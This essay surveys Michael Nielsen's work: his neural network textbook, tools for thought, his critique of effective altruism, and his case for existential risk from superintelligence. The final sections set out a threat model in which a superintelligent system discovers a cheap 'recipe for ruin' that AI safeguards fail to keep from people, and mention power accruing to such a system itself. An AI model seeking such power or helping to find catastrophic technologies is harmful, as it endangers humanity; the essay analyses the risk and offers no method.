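# Michael Nielsen on existential risk from superintelligence and on effective altruism

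## Nielsen's work on AI before he wrote about its risks

Michael Nielsen is a physicist by training, a writer, and a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on science and technology. He first worked on quantum information, the study of how quantum systems store and process information. He and Isaac Chuang wrote *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* (2000), the standard graduate textbook on quantum computing. He also wrote *Reinventing Discovery* (2011), a book on how online tools and open collaboration change how scientists work. The front page of *Michael Nielsen's notebook* lists his current subjects as existential risks, metascience (the study of how science works as an institution) and tools for thought. He lists AI as past work, along with quantum computing and open science.

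Since 2022 he has also published long essays on effective altruism (EA) and on the chance that a future artificial superintelligence will lead to the end of humanity. EA is the idea of using evidence and reason to do the most good possible, and the movement based on that idea. He is attracted to EA and criticises it as someone close to it. He takes the risk from superintelligence seriously, but he thinks many of the people who worry about it have chosen the wrong remedy, because he believes the danger lies in how much power such a system would give to anyone, including the system itself.

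Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that can quickly learn to far outperform an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. The definition covers only tasks where "better" has a reasonably clear meaning and humans are not already near the best possible performance, which rules out noughts and crosses. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn to do about as well as an intelligent human, or better. Neither definition implies anything about today's language models. Nielsen compares people who answer a point about ASI by listing what chatbots cannot do to someone who tries to refute a claim about rockets by discussing bicycles.

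An existential risk ("xrisk" in Nielsen's essays) is a risk of human extinction, a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) distinguishes existential risks from dangers such as the ozone hole and climate change, which he says are mostly not existential but could be catastrophic, affecting hundreds of millions or billions of people. When people object that nuclear weapons or engineered viruses could hardly kill everyone, he does not argue, since the harm they could do would be horrifying enough.

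Technical alignment is work on the AI systems themselves. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes it as developing techniques that make the systems more controllable and less likely to go rogue, so that they do what the user intends without bad side effects and refuse some requests that the surrounding culture considers unsafe. One of his usual examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the first model toward answers predicted to rate highly.

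### The book on neural networks

Nielsen wrote his first neural network as a teenager, while trying and mostly failing to understand backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how each part of a network should change to reduce its errors. He often returned to AI, and between 2011 and 2015 he focused on it and wrote *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a free online textbook. Nielsen says that Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman both credit the book with helping them into the field.

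A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results along with another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In most of the book the curve is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Training means adjusting the weights and biases until the outputs match a set of examples. Two of the book's demonstrations show what such a network can do in principle and why getting it to do so was hard at the time.

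The fourth chapter, *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, is about a theorem that George Cybenko and others proved around 1989. The original proofs use a fair amount of advanced analysis, which Nielsen replaced with graphs that the reader can drag with a mouse.

A neuron with one input, x, outputs σ(wx + b). When the weight w is small, the output curve slopes gently. As w grows, the curve steepens until it is very nearly a step from 0 to 1. The step is where wx + b = 0, which is at s = −b/w. With w = 1000 and b = −200, the step is at 0.2, and the output rises from about 0.00005 at x = 0.19 to about 0.99995 at x = 0.21.

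A second neuron steps at 0.4, and the network adds the two outputs with weights h and −h. Below 0.2 both neurons give 0, so the sum is 0. Between 0.2 and 0.4 only the first is on, so the sum is h. Above 0.4 they cancel. The pair makes a bump of height h, which can be negative. Five such pairs make five bumps side by side from 0 to 1, and with the right heights these form a rough staircase version of any continuous curve. More pairs give thinner bumps and a closer fit.

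The output neuron applies σ to the sum of the bumps, so their heights have to follow σ⁻¹(f(x)), the inverse sigmoid of the target, rather than f(x) itself. Nielsen's test curve is f(x) = 0.2 + 0.4x² + 0.3x sin(15x) + 0.05 cos(50x). At x = 0.3 its value is about 0.11, so a bump centred there needs a height of σ⁻¹(0.11), or about −2.1.

The same method produces towers when there are two inputs. Adding a bump in the x direction to a bump in the y direction makes a central tower of height 2h on a plateau of height h, and one more neuron with its threshold at 3h/2 flattens the plateau and leaves the tower. The network is in effect a lookup table, an idea for which Nielsen thanks Olah.

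Nielsen notes that the theorem is of little practical use. It covers only continuous functions, and it shows that a network can approximate them to within any chosen error, not match them exactly. More importantly, it shows only that suitable weights exist. Some setting of the weights would translate Chinese into English, but the proof doesn't show how to find that setting, or even how to recognise it. The bumps are easy to place because the reader already has a formula for f and can read off the heights. Nobody has a formula for translation, so training has to find the weights from examples, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

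The next chapter is about training that went badly. On the book's running task of recognising handwritten digits, a network with one hidden layer of 30 neurons got 96.48% right. Adding a second layer of the same size raised that to 96.90%, but adding a third lowered it to 96.57%, according to reading-group notes from QData. The drop is small but odd, because an extra layer should at worst make no difference.

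The explanation lies in how training assigns corrections. Gradient descent changes each weight and bias in proportion to its gradient, meaning how much the error would change if one nudged that number slightly. The simplest deep network is a chain with a single neuron in each layer, the case that Primer Computational Mathematics' *Vanishing Gradient 2* also works through. For a chain of four neurons the gradient of the first bias is

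∂C/∂b₁ = σ′(z₁) · w₂σ′(z₂) · w₃σ′(z₃) · w₄σ′(z₄) · ∂C/∂a₄

where C is the error, zⱼ is the weighted input to neuron j, a₄ is the final output and σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. That slope is never more than 1/4, a value it reaches only at z = 0. Weights at the start of training are usually smaller than 1, so each term wσ′(z) is usually below 1/4 too.

If every z is 0, which gives the maximum slope of 1/4, and every weight is 1, the gradient for the fourth bias is 1/4 · ∂C/∂a₄. The gradient for the first bias has three more factors of 1/4, so it is 64 times smaller. In a chain of ten neurons, the first bias's gradient is 262,144 times smaller than the tenth's. The first layer, which handles the raw image, therefore hardly learns, while the last layer learns at a normal pace.

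The gradient can also grow instead of shrinking. In an example from the chapter, repeated in the Chinese reading notes *读书笔记*, every weight is 100. If the slopes are still 1/4, each factor becomes 25, and the first bias in the four-neuron chain gets a gradient 15,625 times larger than the fourth. The underlying problem is instability, since nothing in particular keeps a long product of numbers near 1. Current textbooks still explain it this way. In Dive into Deep Learning's *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, the factors are matrices because real layers hold many neurons, but the gradient is again a product over layers.

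Researchers got around the problem mostly by changing the activation function. *Activation Functions and the Vanishing Gradient* dates the change to about 2011, when researchers adopted the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is exactly 1 for any active neuron, so the factor of 1/4 disappears. The other remedies in InterDB's *Exploding and Vanishing Gradients Problems* are better starting weights, batch normalization (rescaling the values inside the network during training) and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that the gradient can bypass the product.

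Nielsen's later work again distinguishes between whether a solution exists and whether anyone can find it. In 2023 he asked first whether some cheap, world-ending technology is physically possible, and then whether an ASI could discover it.

### AI as an aid to thought

In 2017, two years after he had stopped working on neural networks as such, Nielsen wrote an essay with Shan Carter about what they might be used for. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) starts from the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal that computers should extend human intellect. Carter and Nielsen observe that most AI research aims instead to build a machine that takes over an intellectual task completely, which they call cognitive outsourcing. They are more interested in cognitive transformation, in which people absorb new operations and representations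 and then think with them, as they already do with words, maps and algebra.

Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. A 64-by-64-pixel image of a letter takes 4,096 numbers to describe. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts can produce a close approximation from 40 numbers, called latent variables. To make a "bold" control, the user picks some bold fonts and some ordinary ones. The program averages the 40 numbers for each group and subtracts the ordinary average from the bold one. Adding a little of this difference, called the bolding vector, to any font's 40 numbers makes the font bolder.

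A naive program that bolds a capital A by padding its edges soon fills in the enclosed space at the top. The trained model moves the crossbar down and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, although nobody wrote that rule into the program. This keeps the space open, as professional designers do for legibility. Carter and Nielsen acknowledge that many of the generated fonts lack the tail on the capital Q and that heavy bolding roughens the edges. They also report that in some face-generating models a "smile" control makes faces look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training pictures were smiling.

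One reader of the draft objected to the whole approach in a November 2017 email, which is on the website of the computing research group Dynamicland (2017). The reader argued that invention means leaving behind what people believe is natural, so a tool that keeps its users among familiar-looking fonts or images constrains them. Carter and Nielsen concede part of this in the published essay. They offer such interfaces mainly for everyday craft work, and grant that a perfectly trained model of one common type could only reproduce the kind of thing in its training data. They hope that a stronger model, trained on paintings made before cubism, might lead someone to cubism, but they say that this was beyond the models of the day.

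In their conclusion, Carter and Nielsen imagine that better tools for thinking might one day speed up the development of AI, which would in turn produce better tools, a loop they call "a virtuous feedback cycle". They allow that machines may eventually exceed humans at most cognitive tasks, but say that learning to think in new ways would still be worth doing for its own sake, much as people still enjoy chess.

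Nielsen continued this line of work in *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* (Matuschak and Nielsen, 2019). Andy Matuschak is a software designer with whom he had just published an online introduction to quantum computing that builds memory exercises into the text. Maggie Appleton, in *tools for thought*, quotes their definition of a tool for thought as a context in which users can have thoughts "that were formerly impossible for them". People often asked the two why they did not work on AGI or brain-computer interfaces instead. In the passage that *[Link] Tools for thought (Matuschak & Nielsen)* reproduces, they agree that both subjects are important and exciting, and note that both are more fashionable and better funded. They write that they had wrestled with the choice in deciding how to spend their lives.

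Nielsen did much of this work because he wanted science to go faster. In 2018 he and Patrick Collison, the co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields for an Atlantic article, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). They concluded that scientific progress had slowed enormously for each dollar or hour spent. They called reversing the trend "one of the greatest opportunities to improve our future" in a passage quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, but Nielsen has since come to doubt that goal.

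### Leaving the field

Nielsen took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015. He then decided to stop working on neural networks and declined any further involvement. In a footnote to his 2026 essay, he writes that his reasons were "certainly not solely xrisk", which he thought at the time was concerning but probably quite some way off.

His writing from those years supports his account. The textbook mentions superintelligence briefly and its dangers only in passing, and in 2023 Nielsen remarked on how muted that discussion looks in retrospect. The 2017 essay, which describes a virtuous cycle, does not read like the work of someone who had left the field out of alarm. He says he had worried in a low-key way since his teens in the 1980s, but had put the worry aside because so many other predicted disasters, such as overpopulation, had turned out to be manageable.

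Nielsen's alarm grew after he had left. In 2018 he shared a house with the OpenAI researchers Alec Radford and John Schulman, and watched Radford invent GPT-2, an early predecessor of the language model behind ChatGPT. He found the work exciting but kept feeling that "the long-run effects might well be terrible". He joined a few small AI projects, but found that he could not work well on something he felt so divided about.

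By the time of the 2024 essay, this doubt had become what Nielsen calls a personal crisis, at times "gut-wrenching". It had spread from AI to science and technology in general, and so to the work he had built his life around. He considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist, or taking the neural network book offline. He judged such steps short-sighted and reflexive because he had not yet investigated the underlying question of how a civilisation should handle dangerous knowledge. He left the book online, and the essay, at more than 34,000 words, is his attempt to investigate that question.

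Nielsen remains unsure that he chose well. In 2026 he grants that many people will think his withdrawal a major misjudgement, and admits that he still feels drawn to working on ASI, which would be fun and lucrative and is perhaps "the only way to help create a good future". He weighs the choice by comparing two physicists. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb, and later co-founded the Pugwash conferences, which helped bring about the nuclear treaties. John Wheeler, whose brother died fighting in Italy in 1944, regretted only that the bomb had not come sooner, and went on to work on the hydrogen bomb. Nielsen counts both among his heroes and believes that Rotblat was right, though not with complete certainty. The comparison makes withdrawal look a little better than it should, since Rotblat's departure looks so good now mostly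 because of the decades of organising that followed it.

### Working notes and an imagined interview

Much of Nielsen's published work on these subjects has "Notes on" in its title. He published notes on effective altruism in June 2022, on existential risk from ASI in September 2023, and on two of Bostrom's ideas over the following winter. The label fits these long, exploratory pieces, which he wrote partly to digest what others had said. He has returned to the same questions in later essays and given different answers. He presents even the 2024 essay, which doesn't use the label, as a report on partial progress.

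Nielsen wrote his 2023 notes as an interview that never took place, distilled from conversations with many people. He had meant to spend a few weeks working out what he thought about ASI, but needed several months. He first tried to write a conventional essay and gave up, because an essay or a paper seemed to him to imply more confidence than most discussion of the subject deserves. The imaginary questioner is blunt ("I can't believe you take this ASI xrisk stuff seriously!") and at one point complains, correctly, that Nielsen has talked at length without giving an argument. The interview form lets him answer "I am genuinely torn" without having to defend a thesis, as he would in a paper.

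The drawback of this format is that Nielsen writes both parts, so he decides how strong each objection is and how long the questioner presses it. He partly admits this in the acknowledgments, where he thanks more than thirty people for the conversations behind the notes, including the physicist David Deutsch and the AI researcher François Chollet, and says he expects many of them to disagree, "perhaps vociferously!"

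## Nielsen's criticism of effective altruism

In *Notes on Effective Altruism*, Nielsen (2022) defines EA as using evidence and reason to do the most good, a definition he takes from the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. The movement has its own charities, donors and career advice. Its members work mainly on global poverty, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction. Many of Nielsen's friends belong to it, and he wrote the notes to find out why he didn't, and why their way of thinking felt so foreign to him.

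Nielsen begins with what he admires about his friends in effective altruism. Some of them give away everything they earn above about $30,000 a year, and he thinks it plausible that some have personally saved dozens of lives. As far as he knows, he has never directly saved one. He finds he is often more honest, and sometimes kinder, after spending time with them. He also concedes that the notes lack a first-hand account of what bed nets or cash transfers do for the people who receive them, because he didn't know enough to give one.

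He also credits EA with moral invention. Zell Kravinsky, a real estate investor, gave away almost all of his $45 million fortune and then donated a kidney to a stranger. He had read that about one donor in 4,000 dies from the operation, and he argued that keeping both kidneys would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. Nielsen calls such people moral pioneers. They think of a new kind of good act and carry it out, and others can then copy it, as a friend of Nielsen's did in 2011. Most of his moral pioneers, such as the abolitionists and the suffragettes, had nothing to do with EA. But he thinks EA has encouraged people to ask seriously whether animals' lives matter, or how to value someone living a million years from now.

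Nielsen follows this praise with a warning. He cites Hannah Arendt, who argued in her writing on the trial of Adolf Eichmann that the Nazis had invented a new kind of crime, and that any such crime becomes more likely once someone has committed it. Nielsen calls the example overly dramatic. His everyday worry is about self-righteous people who do harm in a cause they "know" to be good. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, one reader objected that ordinary people and muddled ideologues have also carried out atrocities, so ideological consistency can't be the cause, and the Nazis' problem was simply that they were very badly wrong. The objection is fair as history, but Nielsen is worried about certainty, and people who are certain seldom check whether they are wrong.

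### EA judo

EA judo is Nielsen's name for a reply that turns a criticism of EA into a contribution to it. Suppose a critic says that donors shouldn't buy malaria nets, because the same money would do more good if spent on raising economic growth. The critic has accepted EA's principle that donors should look for whatever does the most good, and disagrees about what that is. A defender of EA can answer that EA exists to have this kind of argument. If the critic's reason is convincing, EAs will move their money and keep the principle. Nielsen thinks that at least half of the outside criticism he has heard is of this kind.

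Nielsen considers this openness one of EA's most attractive features, and compares it to the way science keeps improving its answers. Helen Toner had made a similar case in *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*. She argued that EA, unlike feminism and libertarianism, is a question rather than an answer: how can I do the most good with the resources I have? In her view, the recommended charities are only best guesses, and members should sincerely want critics to change their minds.

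Nielsen admires Toner's essay but still calls EA an ideology, because EA presumes that people should aim to do the most good, which is already an answer. When a commenter listed commitments that come with the question, such as treating everyone as (close to) equally important, Toner later replied that she would include them if she rewrote the piece. Many people reject such impartiality, especially toward their own families, and EA judo doesn't work on them because they haven't accepted the question.

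Nielsen's own complaint is that defenders of EA too often respond to criticism by asking for evidence and a better alternative, and promising to improve if they get them. He has heard libertarians say that EA ignores prices, and others say that powerful white men run its organisations or that any fast-growing movement fills up with careerists. A defender can give the same response to all of these criticisms. Nielsen answers that a principle has to work in practice to work in principle. Communists and libertarians both explain away failed experiments by saying that nobody tried the real thing. Sometimes they have a point, but if they keep needing the excuse, something is wrong with the principle.

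The argument needs a limit, because every large movement has careerists, and if their presence alone were enough to condemn a movement's principles, it would condemn all principles equally. What a defender does after accepting a criticism matters more. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few, revises its list as evidence comes in, so a critic of bed nets can change its recommendations. By contrast, in a Twitter exchange that Nielsen quotes, one person says that bad EAs fall into a "misery trap", and an EA replies that this is a flaw of those people and not of EA. By that reasoning, no number of miserable EAs could count against EA.

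Criticism of EA's institutions is harder to absorb honestly, because the organisations being criticised also decide which evidence is good enough. Nielsen saw a small example of this just after he finished his first draft, when someone announced a competition for critiques of EA. He remarked that its design took existing EA ideas as the starting point.

### Strong and weak EA

In Nielsen's terms, strong EA makes doing the most good the foundation of a person's life. Weak EA uses the principle as guidance, which might mean giving away 1% or 10% of your income and thinking about how your job affects the world. He thinks strong EA is a bad way to live, and that weak EA is hard to tell apart from what many decent people already believe.

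Nielsen's evidence against strong EA comes from people who tried it. Nick Cammarata, a former EA, recalled that in early 2016 his inner voice turned everything he spent into a "death counter" of the lives he could have saved. At $4,000 per life, a $40 dinner would be a hundredth of a death. Most EAs he told about this thought it reasonable. Julia Wise, an early EA, used to ask herself in the supermarket whether she needed ice cream as much as a poor woman needed a vaccine for her child. She also decided that having children would be immoral because they would take too much time and money. The decision made her miserable, and she and her husband reversed it. They fixed an amount to give away and treated the rest as their own.

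The philosopher Peter Singer, who tells Wise's story in *The Most Good You Can Do*, adds that a contented Wise is probably more use to the world than a broken-down one, and that the children of EAs may well do good themselves. Nielsen rejects this justification. He writes that people should care for their children because they are "absolutely supposed to", whatever it does for their impact. He sees the ice cream budget as special pleading, an exception that each person must negotiate alone against a very clear principle backed by large organisations. He wants other principles, just as clear and forceful, to set the boundary, but admits he doesn't know what they are.

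Amia Srinivasan made the case against weak EA in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (London Review of Books, 2015), her review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. She argued that if EA demands the most good possible, it is radical and requires most people to overhaul their lives. If it asks only that we try to make things better, it offers no new moral insight, because every decent person already agrees. The EA who opened *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* urged other EAs to welcome her criticism and try to learn from it. Nielsen agrees with much of what she says. But he thinks EAs made a valuable innovation by building institutions around the idea of doing good effectively, which plenty of people have had.

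Ajeya Cotra gave a better answer in *Critiquing Effective Altruism* (Clearer Thinking, August 2022), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast. Cotra was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives along EA lines. She separated the question of how much to give from the question of how to use it best, and said that EA is distinctive mainly on the second. Someone who gives 10% of their income can still try to do the most good with that 10%, and will probably end up supporting farm animals or pandemic prevention, which few Rotary Clubs do. So weak EA can require only modest giving and still lead people to support unusual causes. Greenberg objected that EAs press one another to give a great deal. Cotra agreed, and attributed this largely to selection, since people who think this hard about giving usually feel a strong obligation to give.

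Wise had reached a similar position. In *You have more than one goal, and that's fine*, Wise (2019) writes that improving the world is one of her goals and being a good parent is another. She spends Sunday morning making her children pancakes and Monday morning working. She takes a donation to a friend's fundraiser out of the same budget as coffee with friends, and doesn't pretend that it is the best way to help the world. This largely answers the charge of special pleading, because parenthood no longer has to be justified by the principle of doing the most good. But it doesn't settle how big each budget should be. One reader replied that if one goal has no upper limit, the others will always have to be justified against it, so in practice he could defend them only as self-care. Wise advises setting the amount once a year, perhaps at around 10%, and not reconsidering it in between.

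EAs disagreed about how much of the misery remains. Wise's husband, Jeff Kaufman, replied on the Forum that Nielsen's examples were at least five years old and that few EAs would now call Cammarata's counter reasonable. Another member thought the problem went deeper, since someone who allows herself ice cream to prevent burnout is still eating "anti-burnout icecream". An anonymous member, who had given up money, career options and relationships for the cause, used the phrase "EA bycatch". Others thought some unhappiness was justified. One compared the present to a bear attack, during which nobody expects to feel relaxed. Someone replied that communists had also believed they were living at the hinge of history.

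On the podcast, Nielsen suggested the Mormon tithe as a model. The church asks for 10%, and members trust it to set the figure, so they don't have to worry about whether to give more. Cotra pointed out that EA has something close to this in the 10% pledge of the group Giving What We Can, although it is harder to set such a limit for a career. She doubts that any principle could find the right balance for people. She said that pushing yourself harder achieves more up to some point and less beyond it, and that everyone has to find that point for themselves. Earlier in the conversation, Nielsen had wondered whether a moderate, lifelong tension might be a good feature of EA, a milder view than he had taken in June.

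### Goods that don't add up and work that nobody can justify in advance

Nielsen's most basic objection is that "the most good" may not refer to anything. He believes there are many kinds of good, with no common unit for adding them up. He thinks putting numbers on them is useful for making choices, but that treating the total as something real is a bad mistake. These are standard arguments against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, and he says he is no expert on them. One Forum reader asked why good should be impossible to measure rather than just very complicated. Nielsen doesn't answer this in his notes, and this objection is the least developed part of his criticism.

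Nielsen's argument about illegibility is stronger. He adapts the term from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, a book about how governments simplify societies to manage them. An activity is illegible if nobody can measure its value or state it in advance. Effective altruists usually respond that they will find a way to measure it. Nielsen thinks this can't succeed in general, because new illegible work keeps appearing just beyond what people have learned to measure, and it includes much of the deepest creative work.

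Nielsen gave historical examples on the podcast. A funder in the 1660s would have seen Isaac Newton as a theologian and alchemist with no project that made sense. Alan Turing, working on the logical foundations of mathematics in 1935, could not have estimated the value of computers because he didn't yet have the concept of one. CERN's most important product may have been the World Wide Web, which no case for funding the physics laboratory would have included. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Calculating it requires listing the outcomes, which Newton's contemporaries could not do. Nielsen similarly described taking up open science full time in 2006 on a hunch he couldn't explain to funders or to himself.

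Cotra agreed that nobody chose history's most important projects by calculating expected value, and added that Open Philanthropy rarely calculates it for individual grants either. She said it uses very simple versions of the reasoning to choose causes (there are far more farmed animals than people, for instance) and then mostly judges people and plans, as other funders do. She asked what rule a funder should follow to find the next Turing. Nielsen said he didn't know and had never been a funder.

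Nielsen's examples are hunches that succeeded, and he admits that most fail. The examples show that careful planners would have missed Newton, which would have been a serious loss, but not how to distinguish him from the other alchemists. Cotra also noted that Nielsen accepts Turing's enormous impact as a fact, so an EA could take the whole argument as advice on how to do more good. This is EA judo again, and it seems legitimate here, provided that some funder acts on the advice.

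### Centralisation, markets and power

Nielsen thinks EA steers people toward absolute advantage, by which he means working on whatever is most valuable overall. Economists usually recommend comparative advantage, working where you give up least compared with other people. A gifted network engineer may do more good by securing the internet than by becoming a mediocre malaria researcher, even if malaria is the bigger problem. Market prices help people discover this for themselves. In EA a few organisations make the recommendations, and when they are wrong thousands of people are wrong together. Nielsen had noticed that the EAs he met used to talk about cash transfers and now talked about AI safety, and he suspected fashion. (In the notes he says he thinks little of most AI safety work.)

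Several Forum readers pointed out that markets can't do everything EA does. People too poor to buy bed nets send no price signal, and neither do chickens or people not yet born. Cotra said that EA has drifted toward those groups. Nielsen partly agrees, writing in his notes that EA probably supplies some public goods better than many existing institutions do.

The reply about markets doesn't answer the worry about who decides. Nielsen had met people who were sure that their own project was the best use of their talents, but who knew that EA funders would pay only for a different one. Cotra conceded that the concentration of money was an important red flag, and that Open Philanthropy supplied an uncomfortably large share of the funding in its field. But she thought this had happened because a few very rich people had become convinced and hired staff they trusted, not because the community had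 chosen it. Her examples were Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Open Philanthropy, and "later Sam Bankman-Fried".

In his notes, Nielsen also criticizes EA as too closely allied with existing systems of power and doing little to change them, but he hardly develops the point. One Forum reader went further, arguing that private generosity can't fix the world on any scale and that only governments can redistribute enough.

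### FTX

In June 2022 Nielsen briefly considered the charge that EA is a cult. He mostly dismissed it, remarking that mountaineering and appreciating Bob Dylan also share features with cults. He did take seriously the danger that a growing movement may attract "charismatic scoundrels", but he didn't think EA was unusually prone to it.

Five months later, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. It had passed customers' deposits to his trading firm, Alameda Research. In *The Tragedy of SBF*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the trial, including testimony from one of his former students, who had confronted Bankman-Fried about $8 billion in missing deposits. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

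One fraud can't show that EA is more prone to scoundrels than other movements, and Nielsen had at least mentioned the danger. But he hadn't connected it with his complaint about centralisation. Even if dishonest donors are rare, one of them does far more damage to a movement that depends on a handful of donors than to one with many.

The collapse also tested EA judo. MacAskill had been an unpaid adviser to FTX's charitable fund. In *A personal statement on FTX*, from November 2022, he wrote that if those involved had committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles" of the EA community. This comes close to the excuse about true communism, although MacAskill also blamed himself for having trusted Bankman-Fried. But "do the most good" doesn't by itself forbid fraud. Someone who believed that stolen money would save enough lives would need a separate rule against stealing, and Nielsen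 had said EA lacked that kind of boundary. This doesn't show that Bankman-Fried reasoned this way. *Sadly, FTX* lists questions after the collapse, including what it implies, if anything, about utilitarianism.

*The Unimagined Good* (Nielsen, 2026) is about the invention of new kinds of good, which Nielsen had praised in EA four years earlier. He doesn't mention FTX in the essay, and he refers readers to his earlier notes for his other objections to EA.

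### Choosing from a menu

An EA with a dollar to give typically asks which of GiveWell's recommended charities should get it. Nielsen describes this as selection from an existing menu. He thinks it is valuable but believes it leads EAs to underrate the people who add to the menu. One such person was Gregory of Nyssa, a small-town bishop in what is now Turkey, who in 379 CE gave the first known unequivocal condemnation of slavery. He could not have selected that view from an existing menu because nobody else was proposing it.

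Nielsen's modern example is kidney donation, and he corrects his earlier account of it. In 2022 he had written that the first person to imagine giving a kidney to a stranger was "presumably Kravinsky". But Joyce Roush, an American nurse, had done it in September 1999, more than three years before Kravinsky. She had heard about an easier operation at a conference and told its inventor, the surgeon Lloyd Ratner, that she wanted to give a kidney to anyone who needed it. Ratner was surprised, since all his donors had been friends or relatives of the patient. The kidney went to a 13-year-old boy. An anonymous American had donated to a stranger about a month before Roush, and Kravinsky was the 134th person in the United States to do so. People had discussed the idea since the late 1950s.

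Nielsen still counts both as pioneers, Roush for donating early and in public, and Kravinsky for his argument. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the figure of 4,000 assumes that the recipient would certainly die without this kidney and certainly live with it. If only one recipient in ten would otherwise have died, the figure falls to 400, which is still uncomfortable for people who could donate. Not everyone admires the donations. Roush's husband said that her plan made him feel ill, and Kravinsky hid most of his preparations from his wife, who was furious.

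The example is mixed evidence against EA. Roush came to donate a kidney through her job, which was to ask newly bereaved families about organ donation, and Nielsen thinks such long, close contact with a problem produces more new moral ideas than grand theories do. But Kravinsky decided to donate his through a cost-benefit calculation that any EA would recognise, and Nielsen's EA friends have given kidneys for similar reasons. In a footnote, Nielsen limits his criticism, saying that EA does encourage moral imagination but doesn't make it a primary focus.

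Nielsen has not donated a kidney. In 2022 he wrote that it would violate his sense of bodily integrity. In 2026 he added that he has a mild autoimmune condition and takes drugs for it that can be hard on the kidneys, but admitted this was partly a rationalisation. He watched a talk by Roush, disliked her, and suspects he was looking for reasons to. He is "frankly scared". When a friend asked Kravinsky whether people who keep both kidneys are murderers, Kravinsky said yes. Nielsen disagrees, but thinks arguing over the word is a way to avoid asking whether he is doing wrong, a question he leaves unanswered.

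## Why Nielsen takes the risk seriously, and why experts disagree

In the imagined interview of 2023, Nielsen says he believes ASI poses an existential risk. He has no strong view of its size, except that it is large enough to take very seriously, and he doubts that his arguments will change anyone's mind. He won't give a "probability of doom", a figure people in AI often ask one another for, because a single number doesn't show how much the outcome depends on human choices. Humanity could make choices that all but guarantee disaster within decades, even without ASI, or choices that make disaster extremely unlikely. He lost patience with the term after hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own decisions had no effect on the probability.

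The objection applies to unconditional predictions but not to conditional ones, such as the chance of catastrophe if the companies carry on as they are. Nielsen makes conditional predictions himself, in words rather than numbers. In 2024 he wrote that if discovery continues under "our existing institutions of technocratic capitalism", someone will probably find a cheap way to do catastrophic damage eventually, and that ASI will probably make this happen much sooner.

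In 2023, Nielsen thought ASI could plausibly be anywhere from a few years to a few decades away, assuming no major war or other disaster, no especially restrictive policies in any country working on AI, and no great change of attitude among the people who build technology. In December 2024, his guess was one to three decades, again barring disaster or strong action. He held this guess weakly and saw a considerable chance that ASI would arrive earlier or later.

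Some forecasters now expect major milestones much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, this means that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the milestone soonest among them, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The milestone covers only AI research, so it is narrower than ASI. But if such a system quickly led to ASI, that would happen years before 2034, the early end of Nielsen's 2024 range.

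### From understanding to ruin

Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of nature lets people do harm as well as good. That understanding may include a recipe for ruin, a simple and cheap way for one person or a small group to devastate humanity. He argues that an ASI could find the recipe, that the safeguards on AI systems would not keep it from everyone, and that someone would use it.

Quantum mechanics is the usual example of dual-use understanding. It underlies much of modern medicine, materials and computing, and also nuclear weapons. In 2026 Nielsen compared such knowledge to a dial. People who learn to turn it one way to improve a treatment can often turn it the other way to do harm. He admits that the comparison fits nuclear weapons badly, since a chain reaction is a sudden change. He leaves open whether deeper understanding tends to produce more good than harm, which he considers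 an empirical question about our universe, and says the two have been thoroughly mixed so far.

Nielsen considers whether recipes for ruin exist by asking the reader to forget about AI and imagine an oracle that knows everything. Could a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare follow an easy recipe, without arousing suspicion, and build a device that destroys the world? Is there an arrangement of 1,000 protons, neutrons and electrons that would do it? These questions are about what physics and present technology allow. He then asks whether an ASI could discover the answers. He separates the two issues because people who hear about a godlike ASI tend to object that no machine could do such things, and so never consider whether the things themselves are possible.

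Nielsen argues that destruction on this scale need not take much energy, though many people object that it must. His counterexample is Ice-9, from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. It is a form of water that is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more Ice-9, so a single crystal could freeze the oceans. The crystal needs little energy because it only rearranges water into another form with similar energy. Nuclear weapons, too, are hard to build because fissile material is hard to get, not because of the energy required. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity.

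As far as anyone knows, Ice-9 is impossible. Some people argue that if it could exist, chance would have produced it in the sea long ago. Nielsen finds this only partly reassuring. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random motion have produced almost none of them, and a designer who understood water wouldn't search at random.

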